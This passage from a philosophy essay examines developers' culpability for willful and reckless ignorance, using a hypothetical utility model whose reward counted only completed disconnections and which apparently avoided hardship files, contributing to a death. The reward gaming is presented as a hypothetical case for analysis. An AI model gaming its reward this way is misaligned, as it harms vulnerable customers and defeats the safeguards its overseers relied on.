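Walter inherits the model from Ines. He notices the log contains very few hardship files and suspects something is wrong. He could find out in an afternoon by running the model on pairs of accounts that differ only in whether they mention oxygen. If he doesn't run the test because a bad result would delay the release, he is in the same position as CarCo's chief. On Sarch's restricted thesis, he may well be as culpable as if he had known.

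But perhaps Walter meant to run the test and forgot. Then his ignorance isn't willful, though he was reckless if he released the model while still suspicious. *Beyond Willful Ignorance* argues that courts should also let some egregious reckless ignorance substitute for knowledge, for the same reason that willful ignorance does. Sarch's book applies this to people who repeatedly and recklessly preserve their ignorance. Walter would be one of them if he put off the test at every release.

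Child worries that reasoning like Sarch's could turn a great deal of recklessness into knowledge. If a man set fire to a building without knowing whether anyone was inside, we might have to treat him as knowing that someone was, unless he had checked every room. Developers might have the same complaint, because they always have more suspicions about a model than they have time to test. We can answer it by considering how strong the suspicion was, how bad the harm could be, and how much work the test would take. In Walter's case, the work would have taken an afternoon, and the possible harm was someone's death.

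Child also argues that two people can be equally culpable without having the same state of mind. The law distinguishes recklessness from knowledge partly to describe offenders' wrongs accurately, and calling Walter's suspicion "knowledge" blurs the distinction. This is a good objection to convicting him of a crime that requires knowledge, but not to blaming him morally, since we can think him as bad as Ines without claiming he knew.

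Ruth had no reason to suspect anything. Volitionists would clear her because she wasn't aware of any need to test the model, and attributionists would clear her if she would have tested it at the first hint of trouble. But if she knew that a hardship file could stop a disconnection and that the reward counted only completed disconnections, she could have worked out the problem, and failing to think of it might be negligent. If Ruth was wholly innocent, she probably never heard of the rule about medical equipment, and we should ask who kept it from her.

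Possibly nobody did. Someone might have introduced the rule after she left, reasonably believing that the model would follow it. Then there may be no one to blame for the first death, although the utility would still owe the family an explanation and probably compensation. After that death, everyone involved would have a reason to check the log, so the excuse would no longer apply.

### Whom people actually blame

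Kirfel and colleagues review psychological studies of how people judge the willfully ignorant. People generally blame them less than those who knowingly cause harm, but more than those whose ignorance is unintentional. Kirfel and colleagues propose that people make these judgments by drawing three kinds of inference.

People infer that someone who avoids information already suspects what it would show, and that knowing wouldn't have changed what he did. In one experiment, participants thought an executive who launched a harmful product was more likely to have launched it anyway if he had chosen not to know about the harm. When the researchers specified what he would have done if he had known, it mattered less to participants whether his ignorance was willful. People also draw conclusions about character, expecting willfully ignorant defendants to steal when given the chance to divide some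 money, and unsuspecting defendants to share it equally. People blame the ignorant less if the information was hard or expensive to get, perhaps because this gives them an innocent reason for not looking.

These findings don't refute the equal culpability thesis, even though participants blamed the willfully ignorant less than the knowing. The thesis is about people who are alike in every other way, whereas participants may assume that someone who acts knowingly has a worse character. Sarch also restricts the thesis to some cases, and an average across all cases could hide equal blame in those.

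The studies describe how people assign blame, not who deserves it. Some philosophers think a theory of responsibility has to fit our ordinary judgments, while others would give up many of those judgments for a good theory. The judgments may rest on mistakes. In the game where people could avoid learning how their choice affected a stranger, some of those who didn't look would apparently have chosen differently if they had known, though people tend to infer otherwise. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people also read a lack of concern into careless acts just because the consequences are bad. Samuel Murray and colleagues found evidence against this for cases of forgetting, where people seemed to care more about whether someone had a good opportunity to remember.

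The same inferences could mislead people about a model. Someone who hears that a model "avoided" a hardship file may conclude that it suspected an illness, would have disconnected the home anyway, and is callous. A log with no hardship files in it supports none of these conclusions. If people blame the model because of them, they may never ask what Ines foresaw or why Walter didn't run his test.
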